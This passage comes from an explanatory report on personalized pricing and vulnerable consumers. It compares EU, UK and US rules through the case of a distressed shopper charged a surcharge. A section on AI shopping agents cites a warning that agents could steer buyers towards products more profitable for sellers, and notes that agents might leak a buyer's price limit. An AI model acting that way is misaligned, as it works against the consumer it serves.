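Article 13 would prohibit personalized pricing based on profiling "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm" when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. A breach would automatically count as an unfair practice, so an authority would not have to prove that the trader lacked professional diligence or distorted the consumer's decision. It would still have to prove four things about Marta's purchase.

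| What an authority must prove | How it applies to Marta |
|---|---|
| The app based the price on profiling | Likely, since the GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's economic situation |
| Marta was vulnerable | Uncertain if her distress left her judgement intact |
| The app knew this with reasonable certainty | Depends on how accurate the score is and what the app understood it to mean |
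| The price was reasonably likely to harm her | Depends on what a court compares the price with |

If only 60 percent of people with scores like Marta's were in financial distress, using the score to set prices could still be profitable, but the app's operator could plausibly deny knowing about her situation with reasonable certainty. At 95 percent, such knowledge would be hard to deny, although the operator might still say it knew only that she was short of money, not that her judgement was impaired. Article 13 would not oblige traders to process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable.

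How courts define harm may matter even more. Marta loses €70 compared with paying the usual price, but she gains compared with having no fridge if the fridge is worth more than €420 to her. The non-worseness claim discussed earlier relies on the second comparison. If courts adopted that comparison, Article 13 would cover little more than purchases that people would have been better off without. The first comparison suits a rule on personalized pricing better, since the app would have sold her the fridge anyway and only the price depended on her profile. Under either comparison, a discount for people in financial distress would normally cause no harm, so the app could continue to offer one.

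The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) had asked for more in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which recommends preventing all pricing based on tracking or profiling "except for price reductions" and prohibiting any personalization that exploits vulnerabilities. Under the first proposal, Marta would not have to prove anything about her state of mind, but the app could get around the ban by listing the fridge at €420 and sending a €70 coupon to everyone without a high distress score.

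Article 12, on personalized advertising, would ban ads based on profiling if they target people known to be minors or use specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain one. Financial data are not specially protected, so the app could still use Marta's distress score to show her its most expensive fridges first, without changing any price. An authority might challenge this as a manipulative interface under Article 10 or under the general test.

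### AI agents that buy for consumers

The proposal also covers software that concludes contracts for consumers. Suppose Marta asks an AI shopping agent to buy her a fridge for no more than €450. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a Legal 500 article by the law firm William Fry, explains that Article 26 would require the provider to let her choose whether to confirm every purchase, only those that meet criteria she sets, such as a maximum price, or none. If she chose to confirm purchases, the agent would have to show her key information about each contract first. According to the proposal's recitals, she would keep her consumer rights even if the agent acted alone.

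If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest with the merchant, Article 26(4)(b) requires the agent to disclose this and ask Marta to confirm, whatever setting she has chosen. Legal 500 infers that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time it proposed a contract involving a conflict. This would give providers a reason to avoid payments from sellers.

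These rules would not necessarily get Marta a better price. An independent agent that bought the fridge for €420 would have stayed within her €450 limit, even though others pay €350. An agent that compared several shops might save her €70, but one that revealed her limit to the seller could cost her another €30. The conflict rule would help if the app paid the agent a commission, because Marta would learn of it before buying.

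Article 26 applies to traders that make agents available to consumers, including retailers that offer their own shopping assistants. A seller that uses a pricing agent only to set its own prices would instead have to comply with Article 13 and the general test. Article 26 also excludes financial services.

### The same case with different facts

Small changes to the case affect which rules can help Marta.

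| Changed fact | Effect |
|---|---|
| The app sells taxi rides | The current duty to disclose personalized prices no longer applies |
| Marta buys in a physical shop that recognizes her phone | The disclosure duty no longer applies, but the GDPR does |
| The distress score uses her searches about depression | The GDPR's stricter rules on health data apply |
| The model predicts that she will accept €420 without estimating distress | It becomes harder to prove knowledge under the rules on aggressive practices and the proposed Article 13 |
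| Marta is 15 and the app knows it | Article 13 would apply without proof of impaired judgement, if the price was likely to harm her |

A pricing model may set higher prices for people in distress even if it never estimates distress. Rules that depend on what the seller knew are weakest against such a model. The disclosure duty and the ban on indirect discrimination don't depend on whether the seller knew that anyone was vulnerable, but each protects Marta only within the limits described above.

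In any version of the case, someone must first discover that other customers paid €350. In cross-border investigations, national consumer authorities can already demand documents and data from traders and make test purchases under a false identity. A test account might not reproduce Marta's history of declined payments, so the seller's records would probably be more useful.

### Reactions to the proposal

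Consumer and digital rights groups broadly welcomed the proposal. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), cites the Commission's estimate that the measures together could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. But she objects that the proposal still leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies deliberately design. For instance, companies could largely keep addictive features if they let users turn them off. That criticism applies less to Article 13, which would ban a harmful price whatever settings the buyer had chosen.

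Domínguez de Olazábal also argues that vulnerability depends on a person's situation, including financial pressure, exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness. Many people in these situations could still judge a purchase well, so the proposed wording may exclude some of the people she wants the law to protect.

Academic reactions were mostly favourable. Christoph Busch, a law professor, calls the proposal the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years and considers its rules on AI shopping agents especially important. His main criticism is that a new safeguard for trial subscriptions would cover free trials but not those that cost a symbolic €1. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. They leave open whether the proposal protects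 consumers well enough from personalized prices and when they use AI agents.

Before the proposal came out, businesses mainly feared a new definition of the average consumer. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, warned that this and similar ideas would create vague standards and upset settled principles. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* presents the argument that courts could already adapt the existing standards to different situations. *Compass Banca* partly supports this, because the Court of Justice allowed for cognitive biases without changing the definition. But no judgment has yet added financial distress to the list in Article 5(3), and the Commission chose to change that list while keeping the general test.

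Industry critics have since turned to the new description of vulnerability. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, Peters (2026) presents the objections of CCIA Europe, which says the description would include addiction and financial distress and calls it "vague, dynamic, and subjective". The association fears that companies would have to monitor users and process sensitive data to foresee their vulnerabilities, contrary to the GDPR's principle of collecting no more data than necessary. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, had raised a similar concern in May.

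For personal prices, the proposal largely answers this objection, because Article 13 requires no extra data processing and applies only when the trader already has reasonable certainty. The objection is stronger against the reworded Article 5(3), under which a company could be responsible for vulnerabilities it should have foreseen. But the current Directive already includes a foreseeability condition, so the proposal would widen an existing responsibility. The objection is also weak in Marta's case, because the app had already collected her data and scored her financial distress to set the price.

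## UK law on vulnerable consumers and personal prices

UK law also allows personal prices and, unlike EU law, has no specific rule requiring sellers to disclose them. But it defines vulnerability more broadly than current EU law does, and it regulates prices much more tightly in home and motor insurance. Since January 2022, these insurers may not charge renewing customers more than they would charge them if they were new.

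Suppose Marta lives in Leeds, and the app charges her £420 for a fridge it sells to most people for £350. The rest of her case stays the same.

### The general test in the 2024 Act

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that had put the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into UK law. Its rules on unfair trading took effect on 6 April 2025 and keep most of the earlier law. Apart from a list of practices that are always unfair, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause the average consumer to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, as a result of one or more of the following:

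- a misleading action
- a misleading omission
- an aggressive practice
- a breach of professional diligence

The Act describes the average consumer in almost the same words as EU law. Section 246 treats her as not knowing anything the trader has concealed, even if she could have learned it elsewhere, so the app could not argue that Marta might have read about its pricing methods in a newspaper.

A decision to buy includes the terms of the purchase. The CMA's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), says an aggressive practice can be unlawful even if the customer would still have bought the product from the same trader on different terms. So it doesn't matter that Marta needed a fridge and would have bought one anyway.

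The CMA can now decide for itself that a business has broken these rules, where it previously had to go to court. It can fine the business up to £300,000 or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Vulnerability and circumstances

Section 247 of the Act replaces the average consumer with the average member of a vulnerable group if a trader could reasonably be expected to foresee that a practice would particularly affect that group. The earlier UK regulations referred to vulnerability due to age, physical or mental health, and credulity. The Act adds "the circumstances they are in", and its list is not exhaustive.

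| | What can make a group vulnerable | What the trader must have known |
|---|---|---|
| Current EU directive | Infirmity, age or credulity | Vulnerability was reasonably foreseeable |
| Proposed EU Digital Fairness Act | Disability, age, credulity, or a circumstance grave enough to impair judgement | Foreseeable under the general test, but known with reasonable certainty under the ban on harmful personal prices |
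| UK 2024 Act | Age, health, credulity or circumstances, among other things | Vulnerability was reasonably foreseeable |

The CMA's examples of such circumstances include mourning, divorce and losing a job. Marta's broken fridge and declined payments could count too, and nobody would have to show that they impaired her judgement.

The group must be particularly vulnerable to the practice, not just short of money. This means the practice is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The app's own records could help to prove this, and that its operator could have foreseen the effect.

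Even then, section 247 changes only whose likely reaction counts. The CMA would still have to find that the app misled Marta, put pressure on her or fell short of professional diligence.

As in EU law, an aggressive practice requires some form of pressure. The guidance describes funeral staff who push a recently bereaved relative towards a more expensive coffin to avoid bringing "shame" on the family. The funeral website in the earlier hypothetical also took advantage of grief, but it is harder to call aggressive because it only quoted a high price and did not pressure the family.

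Professional diligence seems a better basis for challenging the price itself. The standard can include good faith, and the guidance says traders should not take advantage of a customer's lack of experience. A trader cannot defend a bad practice by showing that its competitors do the same. The CMA could argue that raising a price because someone seems too distressed to shop around breaches good faith. The app's operator would reply that it showed the price clearly and that businesses are free to set their own prices.

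### Whether sellers must disclose a personal price

The EU's duty to disclose personalized prices took effect after the UK had left, and the UK has not adopted an equivalent. The CMA lists the information a trader must include when it offers a product at a price. The list covers the total price, delivery charges and the trader's identity, but does not mention personalization.

The app may still have to tell Marta under the rule on misleading omissions, which covers any information the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. The CMA applied this rule to dynamic pricing in its 2025 update, saying that customers might need to know, depending on the case, that prices can change, what makes them change and the range they might fall in.

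By analogy, the app might have to tell Marta that her price depends on her data, which kinds of data matter, and that other customers pay as little as £350. That would help her far more than the one-sentence notice that satisfies EU law. But an EU authority only has to show that the app personalized the price without saying so, whereas the CMA would also have to show that people in Marta's position needed the information and would probably have acted differently if they had it.

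### Automated decisions and discrimination

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. For most kinds of data, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the requirement that a significant automated decision rest on a contract, a law or explicit consent. A company can now usually rely on its legitimate interests, unless the person's own interests outweigh them. Modified versions of the old restrictions still apply to specially protected data such as health records.

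In return, the company must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and have a human review it. The Act defines a purely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so a decision still counts as purely automated if an employee merely clicks "approve".

If a £70 surcharge is significant enough for these rules to apply, the app would need Marta's explicit consent in the EU, but probably not in the UK. Her main protection in the UK would come after the app had set the price. That protection helps people who notice a decision and have the energy to challenge it, but the app chose Marta for the surcharge partly because customers like her rarely question a price.

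The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, protects more characteristics than EU law does when people buy goods and services. For example, sellers may not discriminate on the basis of disability, religion or sexual orientation. They also may not discriminate against adults because of their age, with some exceptions. Financial distress is not a protected characteristic.

Disabled people have an additional protection that could apply to personal prices. A seller may not treat someone unfavourably because of something arising from their disability, unless it can justify the treatment. If Marta doesn't compare prices because of long-term severe depression, and the app charges her more for not comparing, she may have a claim even if the model never used her diagnosis. The claim fails if the seller did not know of her disability and could not reasonably have been expected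 to know. As in EU law, a claim of indirect discrimination does not require this knowledge.

Insurers have more freedom. They may use age to assess risk if they rely on relevant information from a reasonable source, and a similar exception covers disability.

### What the CMA has enforced

The CMA opened its project on dynamic pricing in November 2024. In its 2025 update, it concluded that consumer law does not generally prohibit particular pricing strategies. It said it would be more concerned where vulnerable people pay more than others, or where customers feel rushed because prices may suddenly rise. It also suggested that sector-specific rules might deal with some problems better than a change to general consumer law.

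Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that by October the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers. Since April it had settled seven cases and imposed fines of more than £11.8 million. The pricing cases she describes mainly concern whether customers see the full price, which is a simpler problem than personalized pricing. Three of them, against Gold's Gym, Wayfair and Buy It Direct, led to penalties of more than £6 million.

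According to Nordqvist's *UK competition regulator tells retailers to show mandatory delivery fees upfront* (2026), the CMA told online retailers in November 2026 to include unavoidable delivery charges wherever they quote a price. *UK Watchdog Opens Pricing Investigations Into Gym and Travel Firms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in the same month the CMA began examining whether two travel firms and a gym chain show mandatory charges early enough.

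None of these cases is about a seller using personal data to charge one customer more than another. Anyone can find a hidden fee by clicking through to the checkout, but a surcharge on customers in distress may be visible only in the seller's records. This difference probably helps to explain the CMA's choice of cases.

The CMA's work on algorithms has mostly been research and guidance. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that AI agents could steer people towards products that are more profitable for the seller but less suitable for the buyer. It also warns that pricing algorithms that react to one another can weaken competition even if the businesses never communicate, which could raise prices for all consumers, vulnerable or not.

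The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) holds a business responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. Marta's app could not blame its software supplier for a surcharge that broke the law. Under the guidance, businesses should also fix problems especially quickly when an agent deals with vulnerable customers.

Shopping agents could complicate the test for vulnerability. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that these agents might let buyers stay anonymous while sellers' agents set personal prices. Exploiting Marta's distress would be harder for an app that couldn't identify her. But if her agent's behaviour still showed she was in a hurry, the seller could charge more while claiming that it could not have foreseen her vulnerability.

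### Fair value in financial services

The FCA sets additional rules for banks, lenders and insurers. Its guidance lists four drivers of vulnerability: poor health, life events such as bereavement, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as poor financial knowledge or digital skills. Firms should work out which of these are common among their customers, without waiting for people to say they are vulnerable.

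Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Its price and value outcome requires the price of a product to be reasonable compared with its benefits. Firms may charge groups of customers different prices, but they must consider whether each group gets fair value and whether people in vulnerable circumstances do worse. Separate rules require fair value in insurance.

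Suppose a regulated lender finances Marta's fridge at 35 percent interest and charges other borrowers with the same default risk 20 percent. Under the 2024 Act, the CMA would need to show that the lender probably affected her decision by misleading her, pressuring her or failing to exercise professional diligence. The Consumer Duty requires the lender to be able to explain why 35 percent is fair value for borrowers like her, whether or not its conduct affected their decisions.

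Fair value is still a matter of judgement. Marta may benefit greatly from the loan because she needs the fridge urgently, and if only that benefit counted, urgent need could justify almost any rate. Firms can also take account of their costs and the price of comparable products, which makes it harder to defend charging her 15 percentage points more. Because firms assess value for groups of customers, a loan can pass the test and still be a bad deal for one borrower.

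### The ban on price walking

For home and motor insurance, the FCA added a precise rule about prices. Let p(x, t) be the price an insurer offers to a person with characteristics x who has been a customer for t years. At every renewal, the rule requires

p(x, t) ≤ p(x, 0)

where p(x, 0) is what the insurer would charge the same person for the same policy as a new customer. If it would charge the loyal 82-year-old in the earlier example £150 as a new customer, it can't renew her policy at £208.

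The rule protects her whether or not she is vulnerable, understands her renewal letter or looks at another quote, because it ties her price to one that the insurer has to offer to people who are shopping around.

However, the rule does not restrict the characteristics in x. Suppose an insurer finds that people who buy late at night compare fewer quotes, and adds £40 to their price. The rule allows this if late-night buyers pay the extra £40 both when they join and when they renew. It therefore gives little protection to people who don't compare prices even as new customers.

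### What happened after the ban

Chan and colleagues evaluated the ban for the FCA, using about a tenth of the policies sold by 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers from 2019 to early 2024.

| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022–early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

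New customers' prices rose much faster than existing customers' prices in both markets. The ban should have this effect, since insurers can no longer recover first-year discounts through expensive renewals. But insurers' costs also rose sharply, with expected claims per home insurance policy up 49 percent, so the table alone can't show how much of the increase came from the ban. Profit margins still rise the longer a customer stays, though much less than before.

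Because the ban covered every insurer, the researchers measured its effect by comparing groups of policies on which insurers had raised renewal prices steeply with groups on which they had raised them little or not at all. They estimate that the ban lowered the average price of a motor policy by £6.63, with a range from £0.68 to £12.59. That comes to about £185 million a year, or £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had forecast. They found no statistically significant effect on average home insurance prices. The method could miss some benefits, because insurers that had never raised renewal prices might also have cut their prices in response to stronger competition.

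A small average saving can hide large gains and losses. For example, an insurer might have 40 new customers paying £90 and 60 renewing customers paying £150, an average of £126. If the ban leads it to charge everyone £120, the average falls by £6, but each new customer pays £30 more and each renewing customer pays £30 less.

The data also don't show whether vulnerable people gained. Those who benefited may have included both people who were unable to shop around and wealthy people who hadn't bothered to. The losers could include poorer households that had relied on cheap introductory offers.

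Switching changed only slightly. The share of customers who left within a year fell from 26 to 25 percent in home insurance and rose from 39 to 40 percent in motor insurance. Newer customers became somewhat more likely to leave and long-standing ones less likely, as the FCA had expected. A companion rule made it easier to cancel automatic renewal, yet the share of home policies set to renew automatically rose from 54 to 70 percent, and a limit on the renewal price protects these customers even if they do nothing.

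Eleven firms volunteered figures for the cost of complying with the whole package of reforms. Smaller firms initially spent an average of £5.0 million, more than twice the forecast, and large firms spent an average of £6.3 million. Running costs averaged £0.8 million a year for smaller firms and £1.2 million for large ones. These figures could be too high, because firms with high costs may have been more willing to answer.

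### A general standard or a specific rule

The FCA uses both approaches in insurance, which makes it possible to compare them on the same practices.

| Practice | Fair-value standard | Ban on price walking |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a loyal customer's price every year for the same risk | Unlawful if the price stops being fair value | Unlawful once the price exceeds the new-customer price |
| Charging more to new and renewing customers who seem unlikely to compare quotes | Unlawful if they don't get fair value | Lawful |
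| Giving every new customer a cheap first year, then charging a reasonable price | Probably lawful | Unlawful |

The ban covers cheap first-year offers even when every customer understands them and nobody is vulnerable. Many ways of profiting from vulnerability also fall outside it. But a firm can check that its prices comply before it sends a renewal letter, and the FCA doesn't have to argue about what counts as fair. Most of the breaches the FCA has found were technical errors, such as a system failing to apply a change in a customer's details.

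Firms can also see from a precise rule what to change to avoid it. Chan and colleagues describe two methods. In brand cycling, an insurer launches a cheap brand to attract new customers, raises the price for all of the brand's customers once it has enough, then starts again with another brand. In tiered pricing, an insurer renames its existing policy "Gold" and sells new customers a cheaper "Bronze" version. In either case, renewing customers pay no more than new customers of the same brand or tier, but loyal customers can still pay more than people who switch.

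The number of basic car insurance policies on one comparison site almost tripled after the ban. Firms may have been avoiding the rule, or customers may have wanted cheaper cover as living costs rose. The FCA has to judge such strategies case by case, so it still needs a general standard.

A general standard is harder to evade by renaming a product, and it can cover methods that no regulator anticipated. But a firm may not know in advance whether its prices comply, and an authority may need a long investigation to prove that they don't. Cautious firms might therefore drop useful discounts, and others might keep harmful surcharges until someone challenges them.

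The FCA could write a precise rule because it had collected insurers' records and found that margins rose the longer a customer stayed. No regulator has published comparable evidence for online shops in general on which data raise the prices that vulnerable people pay. A ban on using distress scores would no longer cover Marta's app if it switched to a model that raised her price without calculating such a score.

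## Which price differences are legitimate

Lawmakers who can't list every kind of data that might reveal distress can instead ban personalized prices and list the exceptions. Several US states and cities tried this in 2026. Their exceptions are largely based on familiar reasons for charging people differently: cost, group membership, loyalty, and the effort of claiming a coupon. Some people also defend lower prices for those with less money.

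The One Fair Price Act, a bill that New York State's legislature passed in June 2026, lists grounds for legitimate price differences in unusual detail. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), shows how hard some of these grounds are to put into words.

### Differences in cost

If a shop pays $5 to deliver a heater in town and $25 to deliver one to a farm, it can charge the farmer $20 more and make the same profit on both sales. It gains nothing from the farmer's isolation, so the higher price doesn't exploit him.

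Some people cost more to serve for the same reasons that make them vulnerable. A blind customer who orders by phone may take up staff time that a website customer doesn't. A surcharge that only covers this time brings the shop no extra profit, yet it makes her pay for her disability. US disability law generally forbids businesses to charge disabled customers for the cost of accommodating them. A difference in cost therefore usually justifies a difference in price, but not always.

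Product returns are a borderline case. Suppose each return costs a clothes shop $10. A customer who returns half her orders costs it an average of $5 per order, and one who returns a tenth costs it $1. The One Fair Price Act would bar an algorithm from adding $4 to the first customer's price. But it would allow a $4 discount for people who rarely return things, if the shop used only its own purchase records, disclosed this, and gave the discount to everyone who met the published conditions. The shop could therefore raise its regular price by $4, offer the discount, and charge each customer what they would have paid under the surcharge.

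### Published group discounts

A seller offering a student discount needs to know only that the buyer is a student, which the buyer volunteers. The rule is public, so people who pay more know that they do and can complain or shop elsewhere. Students also tend to have little money, and a discount may bring in some who would otherwise not buy. Total welfare can rise only if total sales rise, however.

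Group discounts are imprecise because a group's average ability to pay is a poor guide to any one member's. A student with rich parents, for example, pays less than a cleaner of the same age. People outside the group may also pay more than they would if everyone were charged the same price, as the adults did in the museum example.

Tinder's age-based prices, described earlier, are harder to judge. The company defended them by saying that younger users had less to spend. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a California appeals court let a lawsuit over the prices proceed because it considered the company's claim an arbitrary generalization that would be wrong about many individuals. Student discounts also rely on a generalization. One difference is that laws and public policy often favour particular groups, such as older people, while Tinder relied on its own market research.

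The One Fair Price Act would allow discounts for broad groups such as veterans, seniors and teachers if customers knowingly say they belong. Sellers could not infer membership from other data.

### Loyalty rewards

A café that gives every customer a free tenth cup offers everyone the same terms, and each customer decides how much to buy. The reward works like a quantity discount. It may also save the café money on advertising for new customers.

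Critics object mainly to the data that loyalty schemes collect. According to Consumer Reports' *New York legislature passes key bill to curb personalized pricing* (2026), the supermarket chain Kroger inferred shoppers' income, education and family size, and one shopper who asked for her data received a 62-page profile. If milk costs members $5 and everyone else $6, a shopper pays $1 more to stay out of such a database.

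Some discounts go to customers because they have not been loyal. Suppose a pharmacy charges $20 for a skin cream but takes $6 off for anyone who hasn't bought it for three months. The One Fair Price Act would apparently allow this, because the purchase history that a seller may use includes the timing and frequency of purchases. Publishing the discount rule would help customers who can wait three months or go elsewhere, but it would do little for someone who needs the cream every month and can't easily reach another pharmacy.

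### Coupons the buyer chooses to claim

A shopper who takes the trouble to clip a coupon shows that the saving matters to her, so the shop doesn't need to profile her to find out. People who would rather save time can pay full price.

Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing*, a law firm commentary, also defends targeted coupons. Its example is a coupon for something a customer hasn't bought in months, which creates value if it leads to an extra purchase. A shop that pays $3 for a shampoo and sells it for $8, for instance, could offer former buyers a coupon worth less than $5 and still profit from each extra sale.

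| | No coupon | $2 coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Former buyers who return | 10 | 25 |
| Profit per bottle | $5 | $3 |
| Total profit | $50 | $75 |

The ten customers who would have returned anyway save $20 between them, and the 15 extra buyers get shampoo they value at $6 or more. Nobody loses, as long as the shop doesn't raise the $8 price to pay for the coupons.

The trouble of claiming a coupon depends on a shopper's access to technology as well as how much they value their time. An older shopper without a smartphone may badly want a digital coupon but be unable to use it. San Diego's council passed an ordinance to give everyone access to digital grocery coupons, according to the City of San Diego.

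A coupon sent to someone who has left a coat in an online cart is a borderline case. The shopper chooses whether to use it, but the shop chose who would receive it by tracking who hesitated to buy. The One Fair Price Act has no exception for discounts that depend on browsing data. It would, however, let a shop advertise a generally available discount to selected people to win new customers or win back old ones. A shop might therefore open a sale to everyone but email the code only to hesitant shoppers. A court would have to decide whether a discount that few people hear about is generally available.

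### Lower prices for people with less money

The argument for charging poorer people less is that a dollar usually matters more to them. In the museum example, the student discount gained students $2,500 and the museum $2,000, but cost adults $5,500. If a dollar to a student counts as w dollars to anyone else, the discount is worthwhile when

2,500w + 2,000 > 5,500

or when w is above 1.4. Someone who thinks a dollar matters twice as much to a student as to the average adult should favour the discount, even though it doesn't increase the number of visitors.

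The aim of helping poorer people supports basing prices on income, but not on willingness to pay, which can rise as income falls. For example, an app might charge a customer more because she is short of money and unlikely to compare prices. A seller that wants to help poorer people can publish a rule, such as half price for anyone who receives a particular benefit, although some people will be too embarrassed to claim it.

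An app could spare a customer the embarrassment of asking for a discount by inferring from an old phone and a poor neighbourhood that they have little money, then quietly charging them less. The One Fair Price Act would prohibit this, even though the customer gains. The argument for the ban is that the app could use the same inference to raise the price of something the customer urgently needed. But people who would have received a discount automatically would then have to ask for one, if the seller offered one at all.

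### Which differences people accept

In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler surveyed residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone, asking them to judge short stories about business decisions. About 100 to 160 people answered each question below.

| What the business does | Share who called it unfair |
|---|---|
| A grocer pays 30 cents more for each lettuce and raises the price by 30 cents | 21% |
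| A landlord raises the rent to cover higher costs, although the tenant will have to move | 25% |
| A chain charges 5 percent more in the one town where it has no competitor, with the same costs | 76% |
| A shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm | 82% |
| A landlord adds $40 to a planned rent after learning that the tenant has taken a job nearby and is unlikely to move | 91% |

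The three researchers concluded that people feel entitled to the terms they are used to and think a firm is entitled to its usual profit. A firm may therefore pass on higher costs, but may not raise prices just because its customers have become easier to overcharge. The last story is the closest to personalized pricing because the landlord uses a fact about one tenant. It drew the most disapproval of the five.

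Discounts again seemed fairer than surcharges. When a popular car was in short supply, 71 percent of respondents thought it unfair for a dealer to charge $200 above the list price, but only 42 percent objected when a dealer stopped giving a $200 discount.

Personal prices can be unpopular even with people who benefit from them. *Open to Exploitation* (2005), a survey of 1,500 US internet users by Joseph Turow, Lauren Feldman and Kimberly Meltzer, found that 87 percent disagreed that it was OK for an online store to charge people different prices during the same hour. When asked about a store that gave them a lower price to keep them as customers, 72 percent still disagreed. That result should worry defenders of targeted loyalty discounts, though people who object in a survey may still take the discount.

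Consumer Reports found in a September 2025 survey that 72 percent of recent Instacart users didn't want the company to charge users different prices for any reason. Taken literally, that answer would rule out student discounts, which many respondents probably didn't have in mind.

Familiarity also affects which prices people consider fair. Kahneman and his colleagues expected people to get used to terms that at first seemed unfair. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst, offered a different explanation to Marketplace in November 2026. He said shoppers tolerate changing air and taxi fares more than changing shop prices because seats and drivers are scarce, while most goods in shops are plentiful. The snow shovel result suggests that scarcity is not a full explanation, because most people objected to the higher price even though a storm had made shovels scarce.

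### US laws and proposals

Lawmakers introduced more than 100 bills on data-driven pricing in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), but few have become law.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State disclosure law | Requires a label on prices that an algorithm sets using the buyer's personal data | In force since 10 November 2025 |
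| New York State One Fair Price Act | Would ban personal prices for most goods and services | Passed on 4 June 2026, but had not reached the governor by 2 September |
| New York City Introduction 891 | Would ban personal prices for goods and services in the city | Passed on 12 November 2026; awaiting the mayor's signature on 4 December |
| Maryland | Bans higher personal prices for untaxed food at large food shops and delivery services | In force since 1 October 2026 |
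| Connecticut | Bans personal prices at retailers and food delivery services, and requires other online sellers to label increases | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Bans personal prices for groceries and household supplies | Starts on 1 August 2027 |
| Seattle | Bans personal prices at grocery stores | Signed in October 2026 |
| California AB 2564 | Would have banned personal prices at retailers | Missed its final vote on 31 August 2026 |
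| FTC draft policy statement | Explains when undisclosed personal pricing may break existing law | Published on 19 August 2026; comments closed on 25 September |

The Connecticut date comes from *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which reflects a later amendment. The firm adds that New York's governor could sign the One Fair Price Act on condition that the legislature revise it in 2027, so the exceptions described here might change.

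The New York City Council passed the bill by 44 votes to 5 (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 891*, 2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani celebrated the vote, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). Under the city's charter, a bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days.

California's bill passed both houses, but the Assembly did not approve the Senate's changes before the session ended (Gizmodo, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*). Another California law, in force since January 2026, addresses a different problem by restricting pricing algorithms that use competitors' data.

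The measures differ most in their exceptions.

| Measure | Discounts and rewards allowed | Other differences allowed |
|---|---|---|
| New York State disclosure law | No label for lower prices offered to existing subscribers | No label for insurers, many financial firms, or ride fares based only on distance and time |
| One Fair Price Act | Disclosed loyalty schemes, groups that customers say they belong to, and discounts based on the seller's own purchase records | Insurance, creditworthiness, prices authorized by law, and location data used for trip costs or local supply and demand |
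| New York City | Transparent offers such as loyalty schemes, two-for-one deals, and veteran and student discounts | Certain regulated activities |
| Maryland | Promotions, loyalty schemes, subscriptions, and offers to keep customers | Costs, local supply and demand, and prices for which customers agree to give data |
| Connecticut | Published group discounts, loyalty schemes, and offers to win, keep or regain customers | Justifiable differences in cost or timing |
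| New Jersey | Published group discounts and voluntary loyalty schemes, both on uniform terms | Reasonable costs, with at most one price change in 24 hours |
| California AB 2564 | Discounts with public criteria, offered to everyone who meets them | Differences based solely on cost |
| FTC draft | Personal prices with adequate disclosure | Personal prices with adequate disclosure |

Maryland's exception for customers who agree to give data could be very broad, since people tend to agree too easily. Its ban also covers only higher prices, so a shop needs a normal price for comparison. TechRadar's *A transparent consistent price at the register* reports concern that shops could manipulate these baseline prices and the "discounts" from them. New Jersey avoids part of this problem because, with some exceptions, it bans personal price differences in either direction.

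New Jersey is also the only one of these three states to let shoppers sue, for up to three times their loss. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that nobody yet knows how courts would calculate that loss. If a profile led a shop to charge one person $4.79 for eggs that others bought for $3.99, her loss might be 80 cents, or $2.40 when tripled. But if the shop would have charged everybody $4.50 without profiles, she lost only 29 cents.

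### Would these rules end discounts?

Industry groups say that restrictions on personalized pricing would end many discounts. In its leaflet *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), the Business Council, an employers' association, agrees that firms shouldn't use personal data to charge anyone more than the standard price, but wants them to remain free to charge less. The leaflet lists offers that an earlier version of the One Fair Price Act would have put at risk. The version that passed addresses several of the leaflet's complaints.

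| Offer | Treatment in the bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Grocery coupons based on past purchases | Allowed if the shop uses only its own purchase records, discloses this, and treats everyone who qualifies alike |
| "We miss you" offers | Allowed on the same terms |
| Birthday discounts | Allowed if the customer knowingly gave the date |
| Senior discounts applied automatically | Allowed if the shop knows the customer qualifies and notifies them |
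| Extra money off an item left in a cart | No exception |
| Delivery app deals that combine a customer's location with orders from several restaurants | No general exception, though an app may use purchase records for a one-time new-customer discount |

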